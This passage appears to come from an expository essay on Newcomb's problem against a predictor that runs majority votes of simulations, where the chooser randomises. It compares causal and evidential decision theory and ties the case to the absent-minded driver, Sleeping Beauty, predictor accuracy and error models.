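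The chooser's answer may depend on how they deliberate. Suppose they start by expecting everyone to toss a fair coin. One-boxing then looks better by $374,750, so they resolve always to one-box and assume that the others will do the same. Now two-boxing looks better by $250, so they resolve always to two-box. They stop there and get $1,000. If they had moved p a little at a time, they would have settled at p*. A causal chooser who jumps to whatever looks best ends up always two-boxing from almost any starting point.

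EDT avoids this if the chooser applies it to p itself. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference. A causal chooser who considers departing from a policy imagines departing once while every other copy keeps following it. An evidential chooser takes their own departure as evidence that all the copies depart in the same way. At p = 0, the evidential chooser compares all copies two-boxing with all copies using some other p, and finds that p* is worth about a million dollars more. According to the paper, when a player faces only one kind of situation, as the chooser does here, the policies that pass the evidential test are exactly the optimal ones.

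So the two theories agree about the two acts only once p is settled, and they disagree about which values of p a chooser could reasonably settle on.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists were arguing about a problem with the same structure long before anyone considered majority votes of simulated choosers. It comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous neighbourhood and has a payoff of 0. The second leads home and has a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel and has a payoff of 1. The intersections look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed another.

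The driver can't plan to exit at the second intersection only. The two pure plans are always to exit, which pays 0, and always to continue, which pays 1. If the driver continues with probability x at each intersection, the expected payoff is

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Even a fair coin gives 1.25, which is better than either pure plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in what happens on the road. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first. On arriving at an intersection, it therefore seems natural for them to believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. They then work out the expected payoff from there:

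0.6 × (4x − 3x²) + 0.4 × (x + 4(1 − x)).

This is highest at x = 1/3. So the driver wants to abandon the plan, although they have learned nothing unexpected and still want the same things. If they continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection, the expected payoff of the trip would drop from 4/3 to 1.

In the reply *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. They treat the driver at an intersection as controlling only the present action, with the action at the other intersection fixed. Take it as given that the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. If this is the first intersection, continuing leads to an expected payoff of 2 and exiting to 0. If it is the second, continuing pays 1 and exiting pays 4. The advantage of continuing is

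0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0,

so the driver is happy to follow the coin either way. The same authors make the point again in *The Forgetful Passenger*: the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

This diagnosis seems right. The calculation that gave x = 1/3 lets the driver change x at the present intersection and any later one, but keeps the probability of being at the first intersection at 0.6, which is correct only for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. A driver who continued with probability 1/3 should be 75% sure of being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the optimal plan is consistent if the driver is treated as a series of separate selves.

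The driver's two intersections correspond to the chooser's four possible positions. In both problems, one probability governs several occasions that feel the same, and a separate toss settles each. Forgetting links the driver's occasions, and there is no predictor. Self-locating beliefs differ slightly between the two problems. The driver's chance of being at the first intersection depends on x, because a driver who exits never sees the second, whereas all four choosers face the boxes whatever p is.

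Piccione and Rubinstein also give a proof, which they credit to Isbell (1957), that randomising at the moment of decision can beat every pure plan only if the agent can face the same decision more than once in a single course of events without being able to tell the occasions apart. Newcomb's problem with one simulation meets this condition, since the agent decides once in the simulation and once in reality. Randomising still doesn't help there, because the two choices contribute separately to the payoff, one through M and the other through K. It helps against three simulations because the value of one simulated choice depends on the others.

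In the two-exit problem, the best policy, x = 2/3, is the only ratifiable one, so a causal driver can't settle on a worse one. But Tewolde and colleagues also describe a longer highway on which the driver gets 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. A driver who expects always to exit gains nothing by continuing once, because they would exit at the next intersection and still get 0. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, though it pays 0 and continuing with probability 2/3 would pay about 0.89. The causal chooser has the same problem at p = 0, because gaining anything would take two departures from the plan.

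### When the best policy is ratifiable

For both the chooser and the driver, the best policy from outside was also acceptable from inside. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this holds for any decision maker who follows the same policy in all the choices they can't tell apart. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to problems where someone else's behaviour depends on the chooser's policy in a more complicated way.

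The first step is to try to replace the predictor with a set of simulations. As the previous section mentioned, the probability of a forecast based on N sampled choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The converse holds only for polynomials that can be written in terms of p and 1 − p without negative coefficients. The majority of three qualifies because its four possible votes have probabilities of this form.

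One of their examples shows that some polynomials can't come from a vote of simulations, however many are run. A predictor that fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p) never fills it for someone who always two-boxes and always fills it for someone who tosses a fair coin. If it decided from N simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever all N two-boxed. But with a fair coin, all N two-box with probability 1/2^N, so the box couldn't be full every time.

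Cooper and colleagues show that, if sampling can reproduce the dependence, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small move towards a pure act would raise the ex ante expected payoff, to first order. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore always ratifiable, but a ratifiable policy need not be optimal. The condition depends only on the slope of the expected payoff, which can also be zero at a minimum, and the payoff can fall as p increases from a poor endpoint such as p = 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, treat the ratifiable policies of CDT as first-order optima. They settle for these partly because finding the true optimum is computationally hard in large problems.

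Cooper and colleagues illustrate the method with twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, each time as though by a noisy majority of three simulations of her twin, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is therefore 6/7.

If she is real, staying silent costs her 2. If she is simulated, her silence matters only when three things come together. The other two simulations in her group have to split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her vote then raises the chance that Theodora stays silent on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. And Theodora must also stay silent on the other occasion, which she does with probability F. The prize is 3. The advantage of staying silent over testifying is therefore

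(6/7) × 3 × F × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2 = (24/7) × F × p(1 − p) − 2/7.

It is zero at p ≈ 0.88, which is the best policy, and at p ≈ 0.36, which is the worst, with an expected utility of about 1.68. Always testifying is also ratifiable, because no simulation is pivotal at p = 0. Always staying silent has the same expected utility as always testifying, but it is not ratifiable. Choosing the bad answer loses little utility here, whereas in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes the causal chooser can lose nearly everything.

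In a second version of the story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora's probability of silence on each occasion is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. This function isn't a polynomial, so no finite vote reproduces it exactly. But Theodora could sample Dorothea many times and put the observed fraction of silences into the formula, getting as close to the true probability as she liked by taking more samples. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works for any continuous function, and that the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the original. In this version the best policy is always to stay silent, and with enough samples it is also the only ratifiable one. The method doesn't cover a prediction that jumps at some value of p.

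Dorothea's credence of 6/7 is, in a sense, an arbitrary feature of the model. You can turn any vote of three simulations into a vote of four by adding one that the predictor ignores. In Newcomb's problem, this would raise the credence in being simulated from 3/4 to 4/5, but a simulated chooser would then have a 1 in 4 chance of being the ignored one. The two changes cancel, so the advantage of one-boxing shrinks but is still zero at the same p*. Cooper and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies never depend on such details.

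### Thirding and halfing

So far the predictor has always run the same number of simulations, and it was fairly clear how the chooser should divide their credence. The right division is less clear when the predictor only sometimes simulates. Suppose the 75% accurate predictor from the first section simulates the chooser if its first coin lands tails and fills the box at random if it lands heads. A person in front of the boxes could then be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails.

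Cooper and colleagues point out that this has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory erased in between. When she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. *Thirders* say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of awakenings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing new by waking.

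In Newcomb's problem, a thirder gives each of the three positions a credence of 1/3. A halfer gives 1/2 to heads and divides the rest equally between the other two, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. With the usual prizes, both should one-box, which has a causal advantage of about $332,667 for the thirder and $249,250 for the halfer.

Causal thirders and causal halfers disagree when M is between two and three times K. Let M be $2,500 and K $1,000. From the outside, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625, so one-boxing is the better choice. A causal thirder agrees, putting its advantage at $167, but a causal halfer mistakenly finds two-boxing better by $125.

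The same error can lead to a bad randomised policy. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and that on heads it still fills the box at random. The best lapse probability is then about 1 in 3,000, which gains about 17 cents over always one-boxing. A causal thirder chooses this probability. A causal halfer underestimates the chance of being simulated, chooses a lapse probability of about 1 in 1,200, and does 21 cents worse than always one-boxing. If the predictor is certain to run three simulations, there are always four choosers, and thirders and halfers agree that the chance of being real is 1/4 and the chance of being simulated is 3/4.

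These results favour thirding only when it is combined with CDT. Cooper and colleagues' theorems assume a general version of thirding, in which your credence that you are in a position is proportional to the average number of times someone is in it. CDT evaluates each copy's choice separately, so every copy must get its full weight. EDT, applied to a policy for all the copies, already includes their joint effect, so a thirder who uses EDT counts that effect twice.

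For example, let M be $1,800 in the original problem with one simulation on tails. Calculated from the outside, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $1,450 against $1,350 for one-boxing. An evidential thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3 and calculates $1,500 for one-boxing and $1,300 for two-boxing, so they one-box. An evidential halfer gives tails its actual probability of 1/2 and gets the same figures as the outside calculation, so they two-box. Thirding or halfing may therefore lead to good or bad choices, depending on the decision theory it is combined with. Payoffs alone can't show which belief is correct.

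### Are the real and simulated choosers one person?

Aaronson's case for one-boxing rests on the claim that "a perfect simulation of you is you". This naturally suggests that you and the simulation will do the same thing, so the only possible results are a million dollars for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing.

That second step fails because Neal's eight cents come entirely from cases in which the copies act differently. A defender can drop that step and keep the first.

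The defenders' best reply is that one person can make one choice and still act in several ways. The person chooses a policy, which then produces an act on each occasion. Someone who decides to toss a coin every morning to choose between tea and coffee has made a single decision, even though their drink varies from day to day. A commenter called Boaz described Newcomb's problem in these terms under Aaronson's 2005 post, saying that you are free to choose which circuit to run, possibly a probabilistic one, but you then give the circuit to the predictor and have to live with it. Aaronson agreed enthusiastically, and says in another comment that the predictor needs to calculate only the probabilities of your choices. So the view Aaronson defended never required every copy to perform the same act.

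On this view, p* is the best circuit to hand over. It is also easier to reach than it is for Neal's causal chooser, because someone who picks one p for all four copies doesn't treat the other copies' two-boxing as fixed, and so never gets stuck at p = 0.

Neal's causal chooser also expects the others to use the same p, but doesn't assume that changing their own p would change the others'. Whether to reason as if it would is much the same question that divides one-boxers from two-boxers in the original problem, and a difference of eight cents doesn't settle it.

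A shared policy also doesn't show that the choosers are one person. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's interpretation of such problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its agents have the same interests, act on different occasions, and can't tell each other what they have done, so they all follow the same instructions. Four strangers would also choose p* if they wanted the real chooser to get as much money as possible and had to agree on one rule before learning which of them was real.

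## How accurate the predictor is, and what its errors do

Most discussions of Newcomb's problem describe the predictor by a single number, its accuracy R. The calculations for a majority of three simulations never needed R, because they started from the predictor's method. But R follows from the method:

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is the probability that the real chooser and the majority both one-box, and the second is the probability that they both two-box. At p*, the best probability against three simulations, Neal gets R = 0.999833, so the predictor is right 99.983% of the time. But when the coin comes up two-box for the real chooser, the predictor is right only about 8 times in 100 million.

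### Overall accuracy and accuracy given each choice

The forecast doesn't depend on the real chooser's coin, so the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability q whichever way that coin lands. When the coin says "one box", this makes the predictor almost certainly right, and when it says "two boxes", almost certainly wrong:

| Real coin says | How often | Forecast is right | Average payoff |
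|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99.983% | 99.99999% | $999,999.92 |
| Two boxes | 0.017% | 0.000008% | $1,000,999.92 |

Someone who knew only the overall accuracy would probably put it into the usual EDT formula:

one-boxing: R × M = $999,833

two-boxing: (1 − R) × M + K = $1,167

The second figure is too low by nearly a million dollars. The formula requires the accuracy given each choice, but R is an average over both choices, and one is about 6,000 times as common as the other. Lewis's version of the test gives a better answer. It uses the plain average of the two accuracies, (q + (1 − q))/2, which is exactly 1/2, just below the 0.5005 needed for one-boxing. So if a chooser who had settled on p* were sure of being real, EDT would favour two-boxing by $1,000, as CDT does. The two acts come out equal at p* only because the chooser may be simulated.

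A predictor can achieve high overall accuracy without any skill when one choice is rare. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes Robert Stalnaker on his first encounter with the puzzle. Stalnaker thought almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90% of the time. Fusco excludes such predictors by defining a separate "strike rate" for each act. The chooser must be confident that the forecast was right given that they one-box, and just as confident given that they two-box.

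Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a high overall accuracy does not determine the solution. Neal responds by requiring the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice. At p*, a single chooser has the same effect as Stalnaker's crowd. The predictor forecasts one-boxing nearly every time, and it is nearly always right because the chooser nearly always one-boxes.

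EDT can still recommend one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Its average accuracy is 0.55, so EDT recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $200,000 against $101,000 for two-boxing. Neal doubts that all of EDT's supporters would give up the $1,000 when they had an 80% chance of getting nothing. Still, the act is some evidence about this predictor's forecast, since it predicts one-boxing for 20% of one-boxers and only 10% of two-boxers. At p* both figures are q, so the act is no evidence about the forecast.

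Wolpert and Benford prove that, for any predictor that can't foresee the coin, if the choice is independent of the forecast and the forecast is right with the same probability above 1/2 for each choice, then the chooser can't be randomising. Independence makes the two accuracies q and 1 − q, which are equal only when both are 1/2. They conclude that a chooser who is free to randomise independently of the forecast can change the predictor's accuracy. This is correct for a chooser with a private coin, because nobody can forecast a fair coin as reliably as a settled habit.

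### Conditions (k) and (k')

Given a chooser's p, the forecast and the choice are independent, but the two can still be correlated across a population. Neal gives an example in which everyone randomises. Half the choosers one-box with probability 0.8, the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Its predictions are then correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, as a proper Newcomb problem requires.

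The average winnings look very different within the groups and overall:

| | Those who one-box | Those who two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Group with p = 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Group with p = 0.2 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each group, but one-boxers are far ahead overall because most of them belong to the group that finds the million. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall figures are exactly what the EDT formula gives for R = 0.8, and would be the right ones for a chooser who didn't know which group they were in.

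A chooser who has decided on p = 0.8 can deduce that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the forecast is certain to be right if they take one box and certain to be wrong if they take two. This breaks Neal's condition (k), that given what the chooser chooses, their other knowledge shouldn't change how likely the forecast is to be right. That other knowledge includes the chooser's value of p.

Neal therefore suggests a weaker condition, (k'), which leaves out "given what they choose". Before the toss, the chooser with p = 0.8 should think the forecast is right with probability

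1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8,

which equals R, so (k') holds.

Even (k') is fairly demanding, since it requires all choosers to be equally predictable. A majority of three accurate simulations is always right about someone who never randomises, but is right only 73.8% of the time about someone with p = 0.8. If both kinds of people took part, each could work out that the announced R was wrong for them. Someone who uses p* causes much less trouble, because the predictor's accuracy for them is within 0.02 percentage points of its accuracy for a pure chooser, and Neal allows small departures from exact equality.

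So a good record doesn't show that (k) holds. Suppose half of all choosers always two-box and the other half use p*. The predictor then correctly predicts 99.983% of two-boxers and nearly all one-boxers, so its record looks almost perfect for both choices. But a chooser who uses p* and gets "two boxes" from the coin toss knows that the forecast was almost certainly wrong.

### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

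Whether a randomised choice still counts as Newcomb's problem depends on the definition. Gallow, reviewing a collection of essays in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, notes that its contributors use the name inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez reserves it for cases in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. James Joyce sets out five conditions, the first of which is that the chooser is certain they will perform an act if and only if their brain was in a matching state at an earlier time. An unpredictable coin toss fails this condition because the chooser's earlier brain state doesn't determine how it will land. Bermúdez's test gives a mixed result, since EDT and CDT recommend the same acts once p is settled but differ on which values of p are acceptable.

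Another contributor, Reuben Stern, suggests that people who think they should two-box should also think that the predictor may be unable to predict them. Gallow agrees that EDT's advice depends on whether the predictor can do so. Under EDT, you should use an unpredictable way of choosing to take both boxes if you have one, while under CDT you should two-box whether or not the predictor can foresee it. A randomising chooser is only partly unpredictable, because the simulations reveal p but not how the real coin will land. Someone who planned to toss the coin and then ignore it and two-box would have p = 0, and their simulations would two-box too.

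Neal sees no good reason to exclude choosers who randomise. To Neal, a rule that leaves the opaque box empty for them seems as odd as one that leaves it empty for anyone who used logarithms while deliberating. Neal is less sure whether the problem allows simulation. A chooser who may be a simulation can't be certain that the predictor has already filled the boxes, which arguably violates the condition that the chooser knows the setup. Neal thinks that if this condition is read strictly, a Newcomb problem with a very accurate predictor is impossible.

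A randomising chooser can't rely on (k), which allowed the chooser to use the predictor's general accuracy as its accuracy given each act. They need to know how the predictor works, including what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### When each simulation can be wrong

So far, we have assumed that every simulated chooser one-boxes with exactly the real chooser's probability p. This assumption fits poorly with the reason for running several simulations, which is that a single one is unreliable.

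Let the simulation error e be the probability that a simulation gives the opposite of the choice it should have reproduced. Suppose that errors strike each simulation independently and that the real chooser makes none. A simulation one-boxes if it should and there is no error, or if it shouldn't and there is one. Its probability of one-boxing is therefore

r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

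With three simulations, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 3r² − 2r³, and the slope of the expected payoff is

6M × r(1 − r) × (1 − 2e) − K.

For someone who always one-boxes, r = 1 − e. If the slope is positive there, any move towards randomising loses money. This happens when

6e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) > K/M = 0.001,

which is true once e exceeds about 0.0167%, or 1 in 6,000. Always one-boxing is then the best policy again, and it stays the best until e reaches about 49.97%. Beyond that, the simulations are so close to coin tosses that the chooser should always take both boxes.

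Without errors, 1 in 6,000 was also the best lapse probability. With a majority of three, once each simulation two-boxes about that often, any more two-boxing costs the chooser more than it earns. Errors count towards this limit just as deliberate lapses do, but only deliberate lapses earn the real chooser $1,000 each time the real coin lands on "two boxes". If e is 0.01%, the best lapse probability falls to about 1 in 15,000, and the gain from randomising falls from eight cents to 1.3 cents.

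When e is 1%, it is well above the level at which occasionally taking both boxes is profitable. A chooser who always one-boxes gets $999,702 on average, because there is about a 3 in 10,000 chance that at least two of the three simulations go wrong. Any two simulations now disagree about 2% of the time even if the chooser never lapses, and when they do, a lapse in the third simulation empties the box. Rare lapses therefore lose about $58,000 in empty boxes for every $1,000 they earn. Compared with always one-boxing, using the p* for error-free simulations would leave the chooser $9.62 worse off on average, and taking both boxes 1% of the time would leave them $853 worse off.

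The same errors rescue a causal chooser from the bad answer in the previous section, where always two-boxing was ratifiable because no single simulation could change the forecast. With e at 1%, a lone one-boxer may find that the other two simulations have split by mistake. If everyone else plans to two-box, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

−(1/4) × K + (3/4) × 0.98 × 2(0.01)(0.99) × M = $14,303.

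Always one-boxing is then the only ratifiable policy. The errors cost the chooser $298 on average but remove the risk of settling on a policy that pays about $1,300.

### Why more simulations tolerate more error

The more simulations the predictor runs, the more error it takes to make always one-boxing the best policy:

| Simulations | Best lapse probability without errors | Randomising pays until e reaches |
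|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017% | 0.017% |
| 5 | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| 11 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 21 | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 101 | 29.7% | 31% |
| 1,001 | 42.9% | 44% |

The last two columns are close because the chooser mainly needs to keep total two-boxing in the simulations at a suitable level, so the coin should produce less of it when errors already produce some. The error threshold is slightly higher because errors also make the simulations less sensitive to p. Moving one percentage point from one-boxing to two-boxing lowers r by only 1 − 2e percentage points, so two-boxing does slightly less harm.

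With 101 simulations, the best policy changes gradually as the errors grow:

| Simulation error e | Best p | Expected payoff at the best p | Always one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.707 | $1,000,283 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.751 | $1,000,237 | $1,000,000 |
| 20% | 0.829 | $1,000,154 | $1,000,000 |
| 30% | 0.983 | $999,992 | $999,987 |

So a 1% error rules out randomising against three simulations, but against 101 simulations it costs the chooser about four dollars. In every row, about 70% of the simulated choosers one-box at the best p. As the errors increase, the real chooser two-boxes less often and so collects less from the transparent box.

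This makes Neal's example with three simulations rather fragile. A predictor whose simulations were wrong less than once in 6,000 times would have little reason to run three of them. If each simulation instead matched a settled chooser 80% of the time, as in the first section's example of why a predictor might take a majority, the predictor would have to run at least 37 simulations before randomising paid at all. Randomising gains a substantial amount of money only against a predictor that gets its accuracy from a large number of votes.

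### Mistakes after the vote

The predictor can also go wrong after it has counted the simulations. Neal mentions that a careless assistant might misfill the boxes after an accurate simulation, so the predictor could have low accuracy even if its simulations are indistinguishable from the real person.

Let the output error c be the probability that the final forecast is reversed after the count. The predictor then fills the opaque box with probability

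c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q = c + (1 − 2c)q.

The constant c doesn't depend on the chooser's policy. The rest is the old fill probability multiplied by 1 − 2c, so the chooser should pick p as though the million had shrunk to (1 − 2c) × M. A smaller prize makes each lapse less costly, so the best chooser randomises slightly more. With three simulations:

| Output error c | Best lapse probability | Always one-boxing | Gain from randomising |
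|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 6,000 | $1,000,000 | 8 cents |
| 10% | 1 in 4,800 | $900,000 | 10 cents |
| 40% | 1 in 1,200 | $600,000 | 42 cents |

A careless assistant costs the chooser a lot of money but never makes always one-boxing the best policy. If the chooser always one-boxes, the simulations are still unanimous, and the assistant is no more likely to make a mistake after one dissenting vote than after none. A small chance of two-boxing therefore still barely lowers the chance that the opaque box is full. Randomising remains the best choice until the assistant's error rate, c, reaches about 49.96%, where the best probability of one-boxing, p, has fallen to 3/4. With any more error, the chooser should always take both boxes.

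The assistant's mistakes needn't be symmetrical. If the assistant sometimes forgets to put the million in but never adds it by mistake, the chooser loses more. The mistakes affect the best p only through the difference between the probability that the box is full after a forecast of one-boxing and the probability that it is full after a forecast of two-boxing. If those probabilities are 90% and zero, the chooser should act as if M were $900,000.

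The effect is easier to see in the story by Cooper and colleagues about the twin bank robbers, where the prizes are similar in size. Theodora goes against the majority one time in six, which is an output error of 1/6. This error lowers Dorothea's best probability of silence from about 0.94 to 0.88, so it roughly doubles how often she should testify, from 6% to 12%.

These two kinds of error make it hard to judge from accuracy alone whether to randomise. Suppose a predictor with three simulations has been right about 99.97% of settled choosers. If its failures come from independent simulation errors, each simulation is wrong about 1% of the time, and the chooser should always one-box. If the failures come from the assistant, the chooser should lapse about once in 6,000 times. Randomising is worthwhile in the first case only if the predictor is wrong about settled one-boxers at most about once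 in 12 million times, whereas in the second the predictor can be wrong about them almost half the time.

### Errors that all the simulations share

Simulations of the same person are likely to go wrong together, for instance because of one misread memory.

A shared mistake that reverses every simulation's choice also reverses the majority, so it has the same effect as an error in the predictor's final output. A 1% chance of such a mistake reduces the expected payoff from always one-boxing to $990,000, compared with $999,702 when each of three simulations errs independently 1% of the time. Randomising against three simulations still gains about eight and a half cents when the mistake is shared, but independent errors make randomising worse than always one-boxing.

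The opposite happens if the predictor carelessly uses the same random numbers in all three runs, because the three simulated coins then always land the same way. If one simulated chooser lapses, all three do, so the vote gives the predictor no more information than a single simulation would. As with a predictor that occasionally runs only one simulation, the chooser should always one-box if the chance of this mistake is above one in a thousand.

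The simulated coin could also be biased. Against 101 accurate simulations, the chooser does best with a p of about 0.70. Suppose the simulated coins land on "one box" only 60% of the time, while the real coin does so 70% of the time. The majority then two-boxes about 2.1% of the time, which costs the chooser about $21,000 on average. If the chooser knew about the bias, they could raise p to 0.80 and still make $187 more than by always one-boxing. If they only suspect the bias, but give it a probability above about 1.4%, always one-boxing is better than using 0.70. Running more simulations with the same bias doesn't correct it, because the majority only becomes more likely to match whichever choice the biased coin favours.

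If a person always one-boxes, the predictor has no coin to simulate, so this bias can't hurt them. That is a good reason to choose p well above the calculated best value, or not to randomise at all.

### Lapses that the real chooser has too

Real choosers may also get distracted and take the wrong number of boxes. In the second version of the twins' story by Cooper and colleagues, a drug confuses Dorothea 20% of the time. If she means to stay silent with probability p, she does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She still makes the intended choice half the time when confused, so she errs 10% of the time, and the formula is the same as the one for simulation error with e = 0.1.

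In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the real chooser and all the simulated ones are equally prone to such mistakes, independently of each other. The real chooser then one-boxes with probability r too, and the expected payoff is

Mq(r) + K(1 − r),

where q(r) is the old fill probability with r in place of p. This is the original problem with r instead of p, so the chooser should choose p to bring r as close as possible to the error-free best value.

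Accidental lapses therefore have the same effect as tossing the coin. A person who got distracted and took both boxes once in 6,000 times would gain the extra eight cents against three simulations without intending to randomise. A person who did so 1% of the time would already lapse too often, so their best policy would be to try always to one-box, for an average of $999,712, which is ten dollars more than if only the simulations made mistakes. Against 101 simulations, someone with the same 1% rate could choose p = 0.707, which brings r to 0.703, and get the full $1,000,287 available without any errors.

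A simulation may take both boxes because the predictor copied the chooser badly, or because it accurately copied a weakness that sometimes leads the chooser to take both. The votes look the same in both cases, but only a chooser who really has that weakness sometimes collects the extra thousand.

### What the predictor learns from its simulations

A randomising chooser beats the predictor because of the chooser's own coin, not because of errors in the simulations. The predictor reproduces the coin accurately, but its simulations are only a sample of how the chooser tends to choose, and the real choice is one more draw that isn't in the sample. Independent errors in the simulations reduce the gain from randomising, and against three simulations even tiny ones eliminate it.

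Taking a larger sample doesn't help the predictor foresee the chooser's actual draw. A chooser who uses the best p against 1,001 accurate simulations one-boxes 57% of the time. The majority identifies the likelier choice 99.9997% of the time, but the forecast matches the real choice only 57% of the time. A predictor that can't foresee the draw can do no better than bet on the likelier choice. Neal notes that an observer who could see p could score a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p was at least 1/2. This predictor would almost always be correct by that standard.

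*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random to illustrate the difference between knowing an agent's probabilities and knowing which move it will choose. Learning that the robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can predict its next move wins every game.

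They also describe an investment game that closely parallels Newcomb's problem. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, and if it cheats, Bob keeps her $100,000. For a fee, Alice can learn the robot's probability of cooperating, but not what it will do this time. Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because Alice would still lend to one that cooperated 99% of the time. He can lower the probability to 5/6, where Alice only breaks even on average and his own average profit is about $33,000 instead of $20,000.

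But Alice, unlike Newcomb's predictor, has money at stake. She can foresee what Bob will do, and at 5/6 the loan no longer covers the fee for inspecting the robot. Kovařík and colleagues show that in the only equilibrium, she refuses the loan and Bob gets nothing. Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box whenever most of its simulations one-box, however much this pays people who take both boxes.

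## Whether the predictor can foresee the coin or read the probability

Randomising helps against a majority vote of simulations only if the real coin is independent of whatever the predictor has seen. A better-informed predictor might foresee how the real coin will land. Another might read the chooser's probability p directly, without sampling any choices, and still not know how the coin will land.

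Foreseeing the coin is bad for the chooser, while reading p is very good for them. Take someone who one-boxes with probability 0.75:

| What the predictor learns | Opaque box is full if | Expected payoff at p = 0.75 | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the real coin will land | the coin says "one box" | $750,250 | 1 |
| The choices of 3 simulations | at least 2 one-box | $844,000 | 0.9998 |
| The choices of 101 simulations | at least 51 one-box | $1,000,250 | 0.703 |
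| The value of p | p is above 1/2 | $1,000,250 | none |

### Coins that the predictor can foresee

If the predictor foresees the coin, the chooser gets M when it says "one box" and K when it says "two boxes". The expected payoff is

pM + (1 − p)K,

which is highest at p = 1. A single simulation with its own coin leads to the same average, but the money arrives differently. Against a single simulation, the chooser sometimes gets $1,001,000 and sometimes nothing. With a foreseen coin neither can happen, because the forecast is right whichever way the coin lands. The coin has then changed nothing about Newcomb's problem.

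How easily a predictor could foresee the result depends on the method of randomising. Neal assumes that the predictor is part of the physical world and can't look into the future. But to simulate someone's thoughts it must also simulate the room they are in, and it might do this accurately enough to predict an ordinary coin toss. A quantum event would be much harder to predict, since on the usual view of physics nothing measurable beforehand determines its outcome.

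The coin toss also has to come after the predictor's examination. Kovařík and colleagues describe a player of rock-paper-scissors who picks at random among three robots, each of which can make only one move. Anyone who inspects the chosen robot learns exactly what it will do. Someone who tosses a coin the night before Newcomb's problem and remembers the result is in the same position as that robot, because their p is already 0 or 1 when the predictor studies them.

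Mental randomising is easier to foresee. Suppose you plan to take both boxes if the digits of your phone number add up to a multiple of four. To you this works like a one-in-four chance, but every accurate simulation of you remembers the same number and gets the same total. Neal concedes that a predictor able to simulate detailed thoughts might foresee this. If it did, about a quarter of the people using this method would get $1,000 and the rest would get the million, for an average of $750,250, however many simulations the predictor runs. With a physical coin weighted to the same odds, and 101 simulations, they would average $1,000,250.

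Picking whatever number pops into your head is harder to classify. The number may depend on details of your brain that the predictor can't measure, so a simulation might produce your number only some of the time.

A computer program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a stored value, the seed. Neal points out that a predictor could copy a digital chooser's state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer. The copy has the same seed, so it draws the same "random" numbers and makes the same choice. The expected payoff is pM + (1 − p)K whether the predictor runs one copy or a thousand. A program can gain from randomising only if it draws random numbers from outside the copied state after the predictor has made the copy.

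### What causal reasoning needs from the coin

A copied coin also changes the result for a causal chooser who may be one of the simulations. With three simulations and independent coins, such a chooser could settle on the best p, because the other two simulations sometimes disagree. If all the copies share a seed, the other two always agree, so no single copy can change the prediction. One-boxing then has a causal expected value $250 lower than two-boxing at every p, and the only policy CDT endorses is taking both boxes, which yields $1,000.

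This assumes that the copies are separate choosers. Neal asks whether a program and its exact duplicate would be two conscious beings or one, and whether the answer matters for anything. It matters here because, if the three identical simulations are one chooser, that chooser's decision determines all three votes, and CDT recommends one-boxing.

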